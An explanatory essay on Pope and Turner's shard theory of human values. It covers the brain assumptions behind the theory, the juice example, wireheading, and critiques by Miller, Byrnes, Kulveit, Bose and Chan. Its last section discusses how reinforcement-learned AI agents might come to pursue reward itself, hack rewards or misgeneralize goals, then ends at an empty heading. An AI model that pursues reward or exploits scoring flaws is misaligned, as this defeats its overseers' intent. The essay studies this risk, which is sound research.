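# "The Shard Theory of Human Values" (Pope and Turner, 2022)

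## The post, its terms and its three assumptions about the brain

Shard theory is an account of how people come to care about things. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in "The shard theory of human values", a long post published in early September 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share informal work. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The post is the sixth of twelve essays in *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith.

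"The Shard Theory of Human Values" proposes an explanation of where human values come from. Pope and Turner think the genome supplies general learning machinery and a fairly crude reward system, whereas a more familiar view is that evolution encoded each drive in the genome. On their account, values from loyalty to a friend to a weakness for donuts grow out of whatever that system happened to reward during a person's life. The two came to the question from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue what people intend. Human development is the only process anyone has seen produce minds that care about particular things in the world and, often, about each other. If it runs on simple parts, engineers may be able to learn from it.

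### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, which here means a signal that strengthens the computations that came before it, so that they run more readily next time. Whether the learner also wants reward is a separate question, which Turner had discussed in an essay that July. Credit assignment determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. In an example from CHAI's short notice of the post, also titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a friend smiles, the reward circuitry fires, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. Pope and Turner call such an occasion a reinforcement event.

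Self-supervised learning needs no reward. The learner predicts its next input, compares its prediction with what arrives, and corrects the error. Over time this builds a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what the learner's actions would lead to.

Economists and AI theorists often describe a decision-maker as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent scores every possible outcome on one fixed scale, U, which it uses in every situation. For each available action, it calculates the probability-weighted average score by adding up P(outcome | action) × U(outcome) over all the outcomes, and it takes the action with the highest average. Pope and Turner doubt that people start out with a fixed scale like this, and their terms reflect that doubt.

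The post defines a value broadly, as any influence on decisions that acts in some contexts. Wanting to see a friend counts, and so does a hungry passer-by's urge to eat a donut. One commenter pointed out that philosophers would call this a "desire", since a person can judge something good without feeling motivated to bring it about. Turner replied that motivation is what matters for alignment, because an AI that believed human flourishing was good but did nothing to promote it would be a failure.

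A shard is the set of context-triggered computations strengthened by similar past rewards. A baby's juice-shard, for example, consists of all the computations that steer the baby towards juice. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as "if a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it". Context means the inputs that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain. The outside situation matters only through those inputs, so remembering a bakery can activate a donut-shard even when the person is in an office. Turner chose the word "shard" with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "shard of desire" in mind, and has warned against picturing shards as little people in the head. He guesses that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

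Readers soon began to use "shard theory" for two things, which Appendix A.2 of the post distinguishes. The shard theory of human values makes claims about how people's values form and what those values consist of. The shard approach to AI alignment studies how values might form in artificial neural networks during training. A reader could reject the neuroscience and still find the approach to networks useful, or the reverse.

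### Three assumptions, unequally secure

Pope and Turner first assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning, starts out locally random. Genes may settle the large-scale plan, including which regions connect to which, but the fine wiring inside a region begins close to random and experience shapes it. For evidence, Pope and Turner mainly refer readers in Appendix A.3 to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. Pope and Turner add one observation of their own, which they call weak, that babies are more helpless than one would expect if genes hard-coded so much of the cortex. It is weak because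 immature muscles would make a baby helpless too.

The next assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning, constantly predicting what it will sense and think. The appendix gives direct physiological evidence for this. In many brain regions, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, an adjustment that would make earlier signals predict later ones. In the hippocampus, which is central to memory and navigation, cells that represent particular places fire in sequence for the places an animal is about to visit.

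Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, using inborn reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. Animal trainers use rewards to shape complicated behaviour, and experimenters have used them to teach mice to control the firing of a single neuron in the motor cortex. The best evidence concerns dopamine. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that bursts of dopamine track the reward prediction error from reinforcement learning theory, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ discounts later rewards. When researchers trigger or block these dopamine signals, behaviour shifts in the direction the theory predicts.

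David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the brain in machine-learning terms, with hard-wired reinforcement circuitry in the regions beneath the cortex and the cortex as much of the trained model. Asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner pointed to the theory's assumptions. He said that evidence that the brain does not do reinforcement learning would refute the theory, and that evidence that the mind consists largely of inborn, special-purpose modules would more or less refute it too. The assumptions about prediction and reward are close to textbook neuroscience. The assumption that the cortex is locally random leaves the theory more open to challenge, because a large argument depends on it. Rishika Bose later checked the account of value learning against the neuroscience in *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024).

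### Why genes might be unable to install a fear of death

Turner made that argument two months before the main post, in *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), which builds on Byrnes's *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts* (2022).

The genome cannot directly wire fear to the thought of death, even if such a fear would have helped our ancestors survive. The circuit would need a connection from the neurons that encode the concept of death, and newborns have no such concept. They acquire it years later, and learning determines where and how the cortex stores it. The location differs from person to person, so no gene can specify the connection in advance. If people do fear death, the fear must arise less directly.

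Turner thinks the same holds for circuits that would detect thoughts about infidelity, seeking power, sunk costs or someone's higher status. Raw sensation is different because cells in the retina sit in predictable places, so genes could well build a crude detector for cute faces and attach it to reward. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees faces the same obstacle as the genome, since nobody can write code before training that will find the "tree" concept in the trained network.

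Turner uses the example of people blind from birth to counter the suggestion that concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, with edges near shapes and persons a fixed distance beyond. Blind people's brains develop a very different layout. If a circuit relied on the usual location of "person", it would miss the concept in their brains and they would end up caring less about others, but they don't.

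A better objection is that the genome needs no address. One commenter imagined it carrying a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had grown, attaching a wire to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. Nobody thinks it literally does this, but imprinting is somewhat similar. A newly hatched chick has a crude detector that makes it follow a large, nearby, moving thing, which is nearly always its parent. Its learned picture of that parent later takes over from the detector. The commenter Jacob Cannell argued that evolution has used this method repeatedly, for attraction and jealousy as well as for parents. Turner was unpersuaded, because imprinting works on things an animal can see, which were never inaccessible to the genome. There is no obvious visible stand-in for "this person is cheating me".

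Jan Kulveit, another critic, said the essay had left out signals from inside the body. Elaborate systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating evolved long before the cortex. On Kulveit's account, the cortex learned to predict the states of these older systems, so its concepts were linked to those states from the start. For example, the thought of an armed stranger quickens the pulse. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

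Turner's essay first put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting kinds of mental event at under 4%. Turner raised the estimate to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% after reading about older debates on animal instinct. In October 2024 Turner raised it to 30%, after the discovery of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that confines chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of the network. If an engineer can steer learning to a rough location, perhaps genes can too. With this revision, Turner conceded a large part of the argument that hard-coded values are implausible.

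### Miller's objection from heritability

In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, criticized the assumption of a locally random cortex on different grounds in *The Heritability of Human Values: A Behavior Genetic Critique of Shard Theory*. He regards shard theory as a new version of the "blank slate", the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience.

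The evidence is about heritability, the share of a trait's variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. Average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home typically made a negligible difference. Heritability is about 0.4 for political values and for the main personality traits. Miller also lists findings that religiosity, moral intuitions, food preferences and consumer choices are heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood. Miller argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and left the rest to upbringing. Brain-imaging studies also find that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex.

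The charge surprised Pope, who guessed that genes explain roughly half the variance in any given trait, including values. Pope replied that the theory is about how genes can influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner had already suggested some ways this could happen, in response to another commenter who raised heritability. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution could hardly have built a circuit for algebra. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. They might also make the reward circuits differ between the sexes and change over a lifetime.

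Byrnes explained the rise with age in a similar way. For example, a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing might have a sheltered childhood and never meet them. When she comes across the arguments as an adult, they resonate. People with similar reward circuits drift towards similar lives, but this takes time. In response to the imaging studies, Byrnes stressed the word "locally". An untrained image-recognition network also has a lot of designed structure, with each layer feeding the next and neighbouring pixels handled together, but it recognises nothing until it is trained.

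The replies seem right to me about what heritability can show, though the point doesn't depend on shard theory. Eric Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does It Mean for Human Behavior to Be Heritable?*, warns against the natural assumption that our genes somehow program heritable traits. Genes build human legs, yet the number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because accidents and surgery cause most of the differences. Voter turnout is heritable, but nobody supposes that the genome hardcodes a way to recognize polling stations. A fear that every human shared equally would have no measurable heritability, however strongly genes determined it.

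Miller's figures refute one version of the theory, in which everyone has the same reward circuits and all differences in values come from upbringing. Pope and Turner disown that version, although the phrase "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" in their summary could be read that way. The figures cannot show whether a heritable value comes from a dedicated circuit or from, say, a slightly stronger reward for company. Miller still objected more broadly that animals reliably evolve to track predators, mates and kin, so the details of brain development cannot constrain evolution very much. He also argued that failing to imagine how genes could encode a fear of death is no evidence that they cannot. Turner agreed that evolution shaped people to behave in such ways, and denied only that it did so with a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks of death.

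### Behaviour that comes before any reward

Specific inborn behaviours are a harder test of the theory than heritability is. Humans acquire some fears, such as those of snakes and spiders, more readily than others. According to a commenter on Turner's essay, recent research favours the explanation that the human visual system is biased towards noticing snake-like and spider-like shapes, which gives people more chances to learn to fear them. This is the easy case for the theory, because Turner allows that the genome can build that kind of shape detector.

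Salt-deprived rats are harder to explain. They approach a cue that signals extremely salty water even when the cue has only ever preceded a taste they found repulsive, so no past reward could have strengthened the approach. Maternal care is difficult to explain for the same reason. Pregnancy hormones alter a female mammal's brain, and after her first birth she immediately grooms and tends her young, which she has never done before. Turner conceded that theories of hard-coded behaviour predict both observations better, and that a shard theory built purely from reward and prediction "loses points" on them.

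### Byrnes on what is inborn

Byrnes accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, but his model still allows for such cases because it gives the inborn part of the brain a larger role. In *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem holds the inborn reactions and drives, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. There are dozens of these, according to Byrnes's *6 Reasons Why "Alignment-Is-Hard" Discourse Seems Alien to Human Intuitions* (2025). The Steering Subsystem also has its own rough senses, which respond to a skittering spider, rotten food, a face or a human voice.

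These detectors become linked to learned concepts through training. When a spider scuttles past, the brainstem sets off a jittery reaction and pulls attention to the spider. A "short-term predictor", probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives the cortex's current activity as input and the brainstem's reaction as the training target, and learns which thoughts go with the reaction. Without the shift of attention, a person who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift would learn to feel jittery about Taylor Swift. After training, being told that there is a spider behind you can set off the reaction, although no gene specified where the brain would store the concept "spider".

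The same arrangement could explain the rats' behavior. A predictor for salty taste would fire at the cue, and a hypothalamus that detects a shortage of salt could assign the prediction a positive value, however the salt tasted last time.

Byrnes's explanation of social drives has more steps. Detectors for faces, voices and gait switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person", and a predictor extends it to people who are absent. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably a simulation of the other person's. A proposed circuit in the hypothalamus then makes it rewarding when someone we like feels pleasure, and unpleasant when someone we hate does. Because that person is often looking at us and thinking about us at the time, the circuit also produces a drive to be liked and admired.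 Byrnes's *Social Drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four streams of reward, for sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. A third version of the original paper, *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts*, came out in May 2026.

If this is roughly correct, Turner's argument holds for direct wiring but gives no reason to expect few inborn drives. "Crude" also becomes a questionable word for the reward circuitry, and Byrnes said he would not have used it. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

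Byrnes is very sure of the inborn detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the steps that involve attention and simulated feelings, and openly speculating about the particular social circuits. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes some supporting evidence. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find specialised circuits that evolved. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that drive mice to seek company after isolation. Neither result shows a predictor linking an inborn social reaction to a learned concept. The essay estimates that a proper test would require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

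## How a shard forms, and what human behaviour it is meant to explain

Even if people are born with dozens of drives, as Byrnes believes, some process still has to turn them into an adult's particular tastes and loyalties. Pope and Turner illustrate this process with a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. They call the story "highly specific mechanistic speculation" and do not hedge each step.

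### From a taste of sugar to a plan

Suppose the genome builds one circuit that monitors the taste buds and the body's need for energy, and produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip, so she becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. At this stage she has only a reflex that moves her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the centre of her visual field. Juice behind her doesn't affect what she does, because she has no internal picture of the room.

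Through self-supervised learning, the baby gradually develops a world model that includes things she can't see. One day it includes juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, grabs it by reflex and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, making her more likely to turn when her world model again includes juice behind her. After enough repetitions, she turns round because she expects to find juice there.

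Planning needs little beyond reward and a predictive world model. A baby who learns to predict what she will see next also learns what her own movements lead to, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Pope and Turner think human planning is a fairly greedy search, in which people extend a rough plan in whichever direction their shards favour, given the consequences that the world model predicts.

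Other rewards produce other shards, and these can conflict. A baby who keeps turning between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither. Pope and Turner suppose that slight penalties train this dithering away, so that the brain settles on one plan through a process they call bidding. An active juice-shard pushes for plans that the world model predicts will end with drinking juice, and perhaps against plans that won't.

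Pope and Turner don't say how strong each bid is or how bids combine. They also leave the learning algorithm open, because they had trouble specifying one that neurons could plausibly run. Udell's overview suggests an algorithm that strengthens every computation from the last 30 seconds except those that were also running just before that. This would strengthen many accidental twitches too, but they would rarely grow into anything larger because they don't reliably lead to juice.

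A rule this crude doesn't easily explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes. An adult can realise long afterwards that a decision was bad, without any new penalty, and Udell admits that shard theory doesn't explain this well. Similarly, someone who sends a drunken text may feel embarrassed later. The embarrassment seems to act as a penalty, but genes can't have built a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner say they don't really understand how it works. Byrnes's proposed drive to be liked and admired is one possible explanation.

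### Why the juice-shard is about juice

Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to want juice rather than the reward itself, even though reward did all the training. Their reason is that credit assignment can only strengthen computations that actually ran. The computations that led to the sip used the concept of a juice pouch. None of them had the form "this will set off my sugar-reward circuit, so do it", because the baby had no such thought. Training therefore builds up a set of influences that use the world model's information about juice.

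Pope and Turner also use this to explain why most people don't want to wirehead, meaning to trigger their own reward signal directly. The baby, now grown up and still fond of juice, might consider having a wire implanted to stimulate her sugar circuit. Her world model would correctly predict that she would drink less juice afterwards, so her juice-shard would bid against the plan. They apply the same reasoning to a pill that would make someone 10% more comfortable with murder. The person's current shards respond to the predicted murders and bid against taking it.

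The argument depends on the order in which people learn concepts, and it is weaker for adults. An adult already knows that cake is pleasant and may well think "this will feel good" just before the first bite, when reward can strengthen that thought. Pope and Turner allow for this. They think "hedonic" shards can form, which would partly explain why people seem to value rewarding experiences for their own sake, and they add only that even self-proclaimed hedonists have substantial values about the outside world. The juice story also leaves out V, the learned estimate of future reward in the dopamine equation. If the brain uses such an estimate to judge plans, a person who understood the wire might come to rate it highly.

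Animals do wirehead when they get the chance. Bose recounts how a misplaced electrode led to the discovery that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain brain areas until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water even when close to death. James Olds and Peter Milner published the finding in 1954. It is compatible with the argument, because the rats had already felt the stimulation, and that reward would have built a lever-shard. Udell treats heroin the same way. People who have never used it can foresee that a strongly reinforced drug-shard would override their other values, so they avoid the first dose. On this account, we would expect people to refuse the wire before trying it and cling to it afterwards, which is roughly how addiction looks.

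### Children, authority and the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner then try the theory on familiar puzzles about human behaviour. The philosopher Peter Singer imagined a passer-by who can save a drowning child at the cost of an expensive pair of shoes. Probably most people would do it, though few of them give the same sum to save a child far away. (Pope and Turner say they looked briefly for a citation on the first point and found none.)

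"The Shard Theory of Human Values" traces concern for children to a crude inborn detector that rewards the sight of a smile, and an inborn tendency to look at things with large eyes. Over the years, a person gets rewards for smiling at children or helping a lost child find its parents. Nearly all of this happens face to face, so the resulting shard is most active when a child is visible and only weakly active when the person reads or hears about distant suffering. The paper explains scope insensitivity in the same way. People will pay more to protect more children, but far less than proportionally more, because the shard was trained in one-to-one encounters, which didn't teach it to respond to the number of children.

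One commenter doubted that an adult who had missed a few rewards for kindness would care less about a drowning child, since understanding what is happening should be enough to make them care. The drowning-child example also doesn't distinguish shard theory from its rivals, because an inborn circuit that responded to a crying face would also favour visible children, without any history of rewarded kindness.

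Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s better illustrate how shards depend on context. A man in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. About two-thirds went all the way to the highest voltage in the standard version, but only about a fifth did when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers reinforce obedience in childhood, and that an authority figure in the room recreates that context. They don't claim they could have predicted the rates.

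The most persuasive example is the shopper who takes a longer route through the supermarket to avoid the sweets. An expected-utility maximiser that cared about sweets, health and leisure would decide whether to buy sweets, and walking past them would not change its decision. But if seeing sweets activates a sweet-shard, the shards that can plan have a reason to keep the sweets out of sight. Udell also describes a drinker who alternates between bingeing and carefully avoiding bars, and a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical there.

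Udell describes these stories as negotiations, with the larger shards clever enough to scheme against one another. That goes further than the original post, in which most shards are about as sophisticated as a thermostat and none has its own world model. Self-control is also an old topic outside shard theory. Another commenter linked the supermarket example to the dispute in moral philosophy between actualists, who tell people to plan around what they would in fact do next, and possibilists, who tell them to take the short route and resist. An expected-utility maximiser that could not bind its future self would also avoid the aisle. Shard theory adds an explanation of why the future self would choose differently.

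### Sunk costs and the price of a day

People often persist with a project because of what they have already put into it. Pope and Turner see two causes. The shards active during a project are largely those that bid to start it, so they keep bidding for it. Shards also respond more strongly to concrete situations than to imagined ones, which gives the current project an advantage over any alternative. Pope and Turner similarly explain projection bias, the tendency to make choices for the future as if one's feelings will stay the same. A well-fed person may choose fruit for later despite knowing that they will crave chocolate, because the shards related to that craving are barely active when they choose.

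Their example about money can be worked through exactly. Offered $500 today or $505 tomorrow, people tend to take the $500. Offered $500 in 365 days or $505 in 366 days, they tend to wait for the $505. The standard economic model multiplies the value of money by a constant factor, d, for each day of delay. Choosing $500 today then means that

500 > 505 × d, so d < 500/505 ≈ 0.990.

The later choice is between 500 × d³⁶⁵ and 505 × d³⁶⁶. Dividing both by d³⁶⁵ gives 500 and 505 × d, the same comparison as before, so someone who takes the $500 in the first choice should also take it in the later one. A daily factor this low is also implausible over longer periods. Since 0.990099³⁶⁵ is about 0.026, a promise of $1,000 in a year would be worth at most about $26 today.

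Economists can fit both choices with a hyperbolic formula, which divides the value of money by 1 + kt after t days. For any k above 0.01, a person prefers the $500 today but the $505 in the later pair. Pope and Turner accept that the formula may describe people well, but suspect that nobody's brain calculates a discount. They propose instead that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards. A full explanation would have to show why, and they concede that they "do not think we have a satisfying story here yet".

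One of the readers' suggestions was that people have reliably received money offered on the spot but not always money promised for later, so the "someone is offering me this now" context has had more reinforcement. This gives a testable prediction that people raised by adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait. But a person without shards who reasoned sensibly about broken promises would show the same pattern.

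### What the theory rules out

Shard theory would explain very little if its users could invent a suitable history for any behaviour. Pope and Turner address this objection with a hypothetical finding that people become timid and easier to sell things to when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They found no past rewards that could have tied timidity to sunflowers, so they concluded that no such shard exists. Turner has made the same point about Milgram's obedience experiments, saying that under shard theory it would be surprising if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

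A commenter replied that a history is easy to supply. Sunflowers resemble other pleasant and peaceful things, and places that are not school or work, so a shard linking nature with timidity might respond to them. The commenter was then asked how those experiences would produce timidity in particular, which is a fair question. Still, Pope and Turner knew the finding was false when they looked for a history. If a psychologist had published it, somebody could probably have told a story about childhood walks at least as detailed as the one about obedience to teachers, for which the post gives no measurements either.

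Pope and Turner also report that pigeons in one condition of the fourth experiment in a study of sunk costs seemed to behave contrary to their explanation. They add that the literature on biases is probably too varied for any theory to fit all of it, and that they may have misjudged what shard theory implies. Both could be true, but the second matters more, because it means that even they can't be sure what the theory predicts about pigeons in such an experiment.

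Romantic jealousy was also hard to explain. When a reader asked how simple rewards could make someone mind when their partner laughs at another person's jokes, the reply was "I don't know", followed by guesses about imitation, culture and past experiences of ending up alone.

Turner argues for testing the theory through its assumptions about the brain because a person's shards depend heavily on their history of rewards. Different histories can produce very different values, and since people vary so much, Turner sees no reason why a theory of human values should rule out many of them. This is reasonable, but evidence that the brain learns from reward would support any theory built on reinforcement learning. Testing shard theory in particular would require predicting a learner's values in advance from its reward history, which is hardly possible with people.

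Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, considers it confused to ask what shard theory predicts, and treats the theory as a collection of related claims to judge one at a time. This approach helps with a question from another commenter, who compared the theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo has a network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates the chance of winning. The commenter asked what anyone gains by replacing "a learned value network" with "shards", since neural networks learn context-dependent behaviour anyway.

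For most of the examples above, the shard account seems to differ very little from one based on a value network. The two do differ on wireheading. A value network learns to predict reward, so a sufficiently accurate one would give the wire a high score. In Pope and Turner's account, shards usually don't predict reward, and the juice-shard would oppose the wire however accurate the world model became.

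### Bose's comparison with neuroscience

Pope and Turner acknowledge that the post leaves out several ways in which people acquire values. They set aside imitation and absorbing the surrounding culture. They don't explain how people revise their principles by reasoning about morality, without any outside reward. They also don't discuss learned reinforcers, such as money or praise, which become rewarding because they have often accompanied other rewards.

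Udell sketches an account of moral reasoning in which shards that bargain well would look for a common rule that gives each of them what it pushes for in its own contexts. The rule's verdicts in other contexts would be arbitrary, which might be why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to moral theories. But imitation and culture, which are central to Bose's assessment, remain a large omission.

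Bose, who had just finished a degree in cognitive science, published the comparison in June 2024. It goes through nine theses that the researcher Lawrence Chan drew from the shard theory posts. Bose finds that shard theory's emphasis on context matches what psychologists know about conditioning, the learning of associations with reward and punishment. In a 2016 experiment, for instance, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money later caught their attention more quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

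Conditioning is only one kind of learning. Bose describes a second attention system that directs the mind according to its goals, as when a student tries to follow a lecture. Conscious, goal-directed plans can interrupt a conditioned urge. For example, someone might reach for a juice box, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. Bose thinks that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. An urge doesn't require a concept, so a child may grab the juice box without ever having formed the idea of liking it.

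A commenter with 23 years in computational neuroscience agreed entirely, and added that people choose explicit goals through a process distinct from habit. Pope and Turner's planner partly allows for this, since shards can be sophisticated and can reason about other shards. But they say little about how sophisticated shards arise, and these account for most adult behaviour.

The longest exchange was about Bose's criticism of Chan's sixth thesis, that the values a learner forms depend heavily on the order of its experiences and relatively little on its architecture. Bose objected that a dog given a person's experiences would surely end up with different values. A commenter answered that shard theory predicts this too, because a dog's brain would find different tastes rewarding and its weaker abilities would lead to different experiences. For example, a dog that never learned to read could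 not come to value reading.

On this reading, architecture matters little only when rewards and abilities are equal. The commenter drew the testable prediction that deafness should affect a person's values in the same way whether its cause is in the ear or the brain. Chan's example had been two kinds of artificial network trained on the same data in the same order, and the commenter conceded that the thesis could mislead when applied to animals. The reply saves the thesis by narrowing it a good deal, since differences in rewards and abilities are most of what people mean by a difference between brains.

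### How much of it was new

LessWrong users vote each year on which older posts have held up. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks "The shard theory of human values" 49th out of 168 eligible posts and Turner's essay on the genome 146th. In a review of the main post, Jan Kulveit judged most of its claims to be at least approximately true, but wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". Kulveit traced the true claims mainly to work on predictive processing and active inference, which treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, and to models of the mind as many interacting agents. Kulveit thought the new claims seemed confused, especially the one about the genome, and that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

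Another reader quoted an account of decision-making in the lamprey, a primitive fish, whose brain regions each specialise in a behaviour such as fleeing or mating. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, which selects the strongest. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, which hold every behaviour in check until its bid wins. The reader took the resemblance as support for shard theory. The resemblance is close, and the lamprey account includes the selection rule that Pope and Turner leave out, but it does not show that reward creates the regions that bid.

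Shard theory has also been compared with the theory of constructed preferences in behavioural economics. The economist Douglas Bernheim argues that people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with context. The reply was that Bernheim wants to identify the situations in which people choose with good information and infer their preferences from those choices, whereas shard theory is meant to predict which circuits will form from a given starting point and reward system. It could therefore explain where context-dependent preferences come from. The aims do differ, but shard theory has no stated learning rule, so it is some way from making such predictions.

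Another reviewer thought shard theory mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers assume by default, that a neural network is a set of heuristics. The reviewer also thought its advocates had neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner disagreed with both criticisms. Turner understood the usual assumption to be that a network is a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory concerns interlocking heuristics that gradually build up intelligence, and the order in which they develop. On the second criticism, Turner had already written about how shards might converge on something like a utility function.

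Turner described feeling "gaslit" by people who said that they had invented the theory long ago, or that everyone already knew it, but who didn't seem to understand it. Turner had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards. Tired of arguing on the forum, Turner decided to look for shards in trained networks instead.

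## What the theory implies for training AI, and the objections

"The Shard Theory of Human Values" is about people. In companion essays, Turner worked out what the theory might mean for AI, and much of the debate over shard theory as an approach to alignment is about those essays.

### Reward as a chisel

In July 2022 Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, in response to alignment researchers who seemed to assume that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would want reward. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a robot gets reward for picking up trash. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens the routines that recognise trash, head towards it and put it away, rather than giving the robot information about how good it is to have the trash put away. The trained robot's behaviour is the combined result of those routines.

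Turner makes two claims about reward. First, he expects that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, which uses reward to adjust a neural network, will not primarily value reward for its own sake, for the same reason that the baby comes to want juice. Second, he argues that reward is an event in training that changes the network, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes, so the numbers an engineer assigns don't automatically describe what the trained agent will value. Someone could accept the second claim and still reject the first.

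Researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, finding an objective that would be safe to maximise, and inner alignment, getting the agent to pursue that objective. In Turner's view, this is a bad way to divide the problem. He would drop the first task and study which rewards produce which values. An imperfect reward could then be good enough if it reliably produced an agent with good values.

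Some readers accepted the basic idea but thought Turner had overstated it, or that fewer people were making the mistake than the essay implied. Turner later narrowed the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, in which a network chooses actions without using a model to plan, and reward adjusts the network during training. Agents that choose plans by predicting how much reward each would bring do aim at reward by design. One commenter pointed out that people plan with a model at least sometimes, and doubted that the narrowed claim would cover any highly capable agent.

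### Chan's objection and the wolves with sniper rifles

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan summarized the research programme in nine theses. The first three describe an agent made of shards, which mostly care about things in the agent's world model and bid for plans. The fourth is that reward is a poor guide to what the agent pursues, and the fifth is that shards capable of planning will take control. The sixth, which Bose disputed, concerns the order of experiences and the network's architecture. The seventh is that designers can reliably shape an agent's values through their choice of rewards. The eighth is that designers need not treat "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, as a separate problem. The ninth is that the theory describes human values well.

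Chan's main objection was to the fourth. Everyone agreed that an agent can learn a stand-in for what earns reward. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. But if the agent also trains on levels with the coin elsewhere, running right no longer always works. As the tasks become more varied, fewer stand-ins match the reward on all of them. Chan therefore expected training to favour agents that pursue some representation of reward itself.

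Turner replied that arguments of this form would also support false conclusions. A gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little biology might reason that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would leave far more offspring than other wolves. They won't, because no series of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle. Similarly, showing that reward-seeking would score well does not show that training can produce it.

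Training adjusts an agent only in response to what happens during training. Suppose a program playing StarCraft could earn a million extra points through a glitch that needs 300 exact moves in a row. It will almost certainly never make those moves by chance, so training will never reinforce them. Turner also pointed out that trained agents often fail to maximise reward even on the tasks they trained on. The feedback is also ambiguous, because an agent that always seeks human approval would so far have earned the same reward as one that will seek it only until next year.

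Chan and Byrnes also disagreed about whether programmers could prevent the problem. Byrnes said programmers would choose training methods that avoided reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. He also thought a sufficiently self-aware AI might avoid wireheading, much as he has never tried cocaine. Chan answered that programmers who stop training when a second measure looks good are in effect selecting for the sum of the two measures. Turner thought this selection was much weaker, because training never uses the second measure to adjust the network. For instance, picking the best of 12 training runs provides at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection.

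In that exchange, Turner still gave about a 60% chance that agents would care about reward for its own sake to some degree, as Turner thinks people do. Turner put the chance that they would make decisions mainly on the basis of something very closely tied to reward, such as the stored reward value, at roughly 2–5%. Chan thought reward hacking was quite likely by default but far from inevitable. The two differed mostly over how large a role reward would play.

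### Evidence from language models

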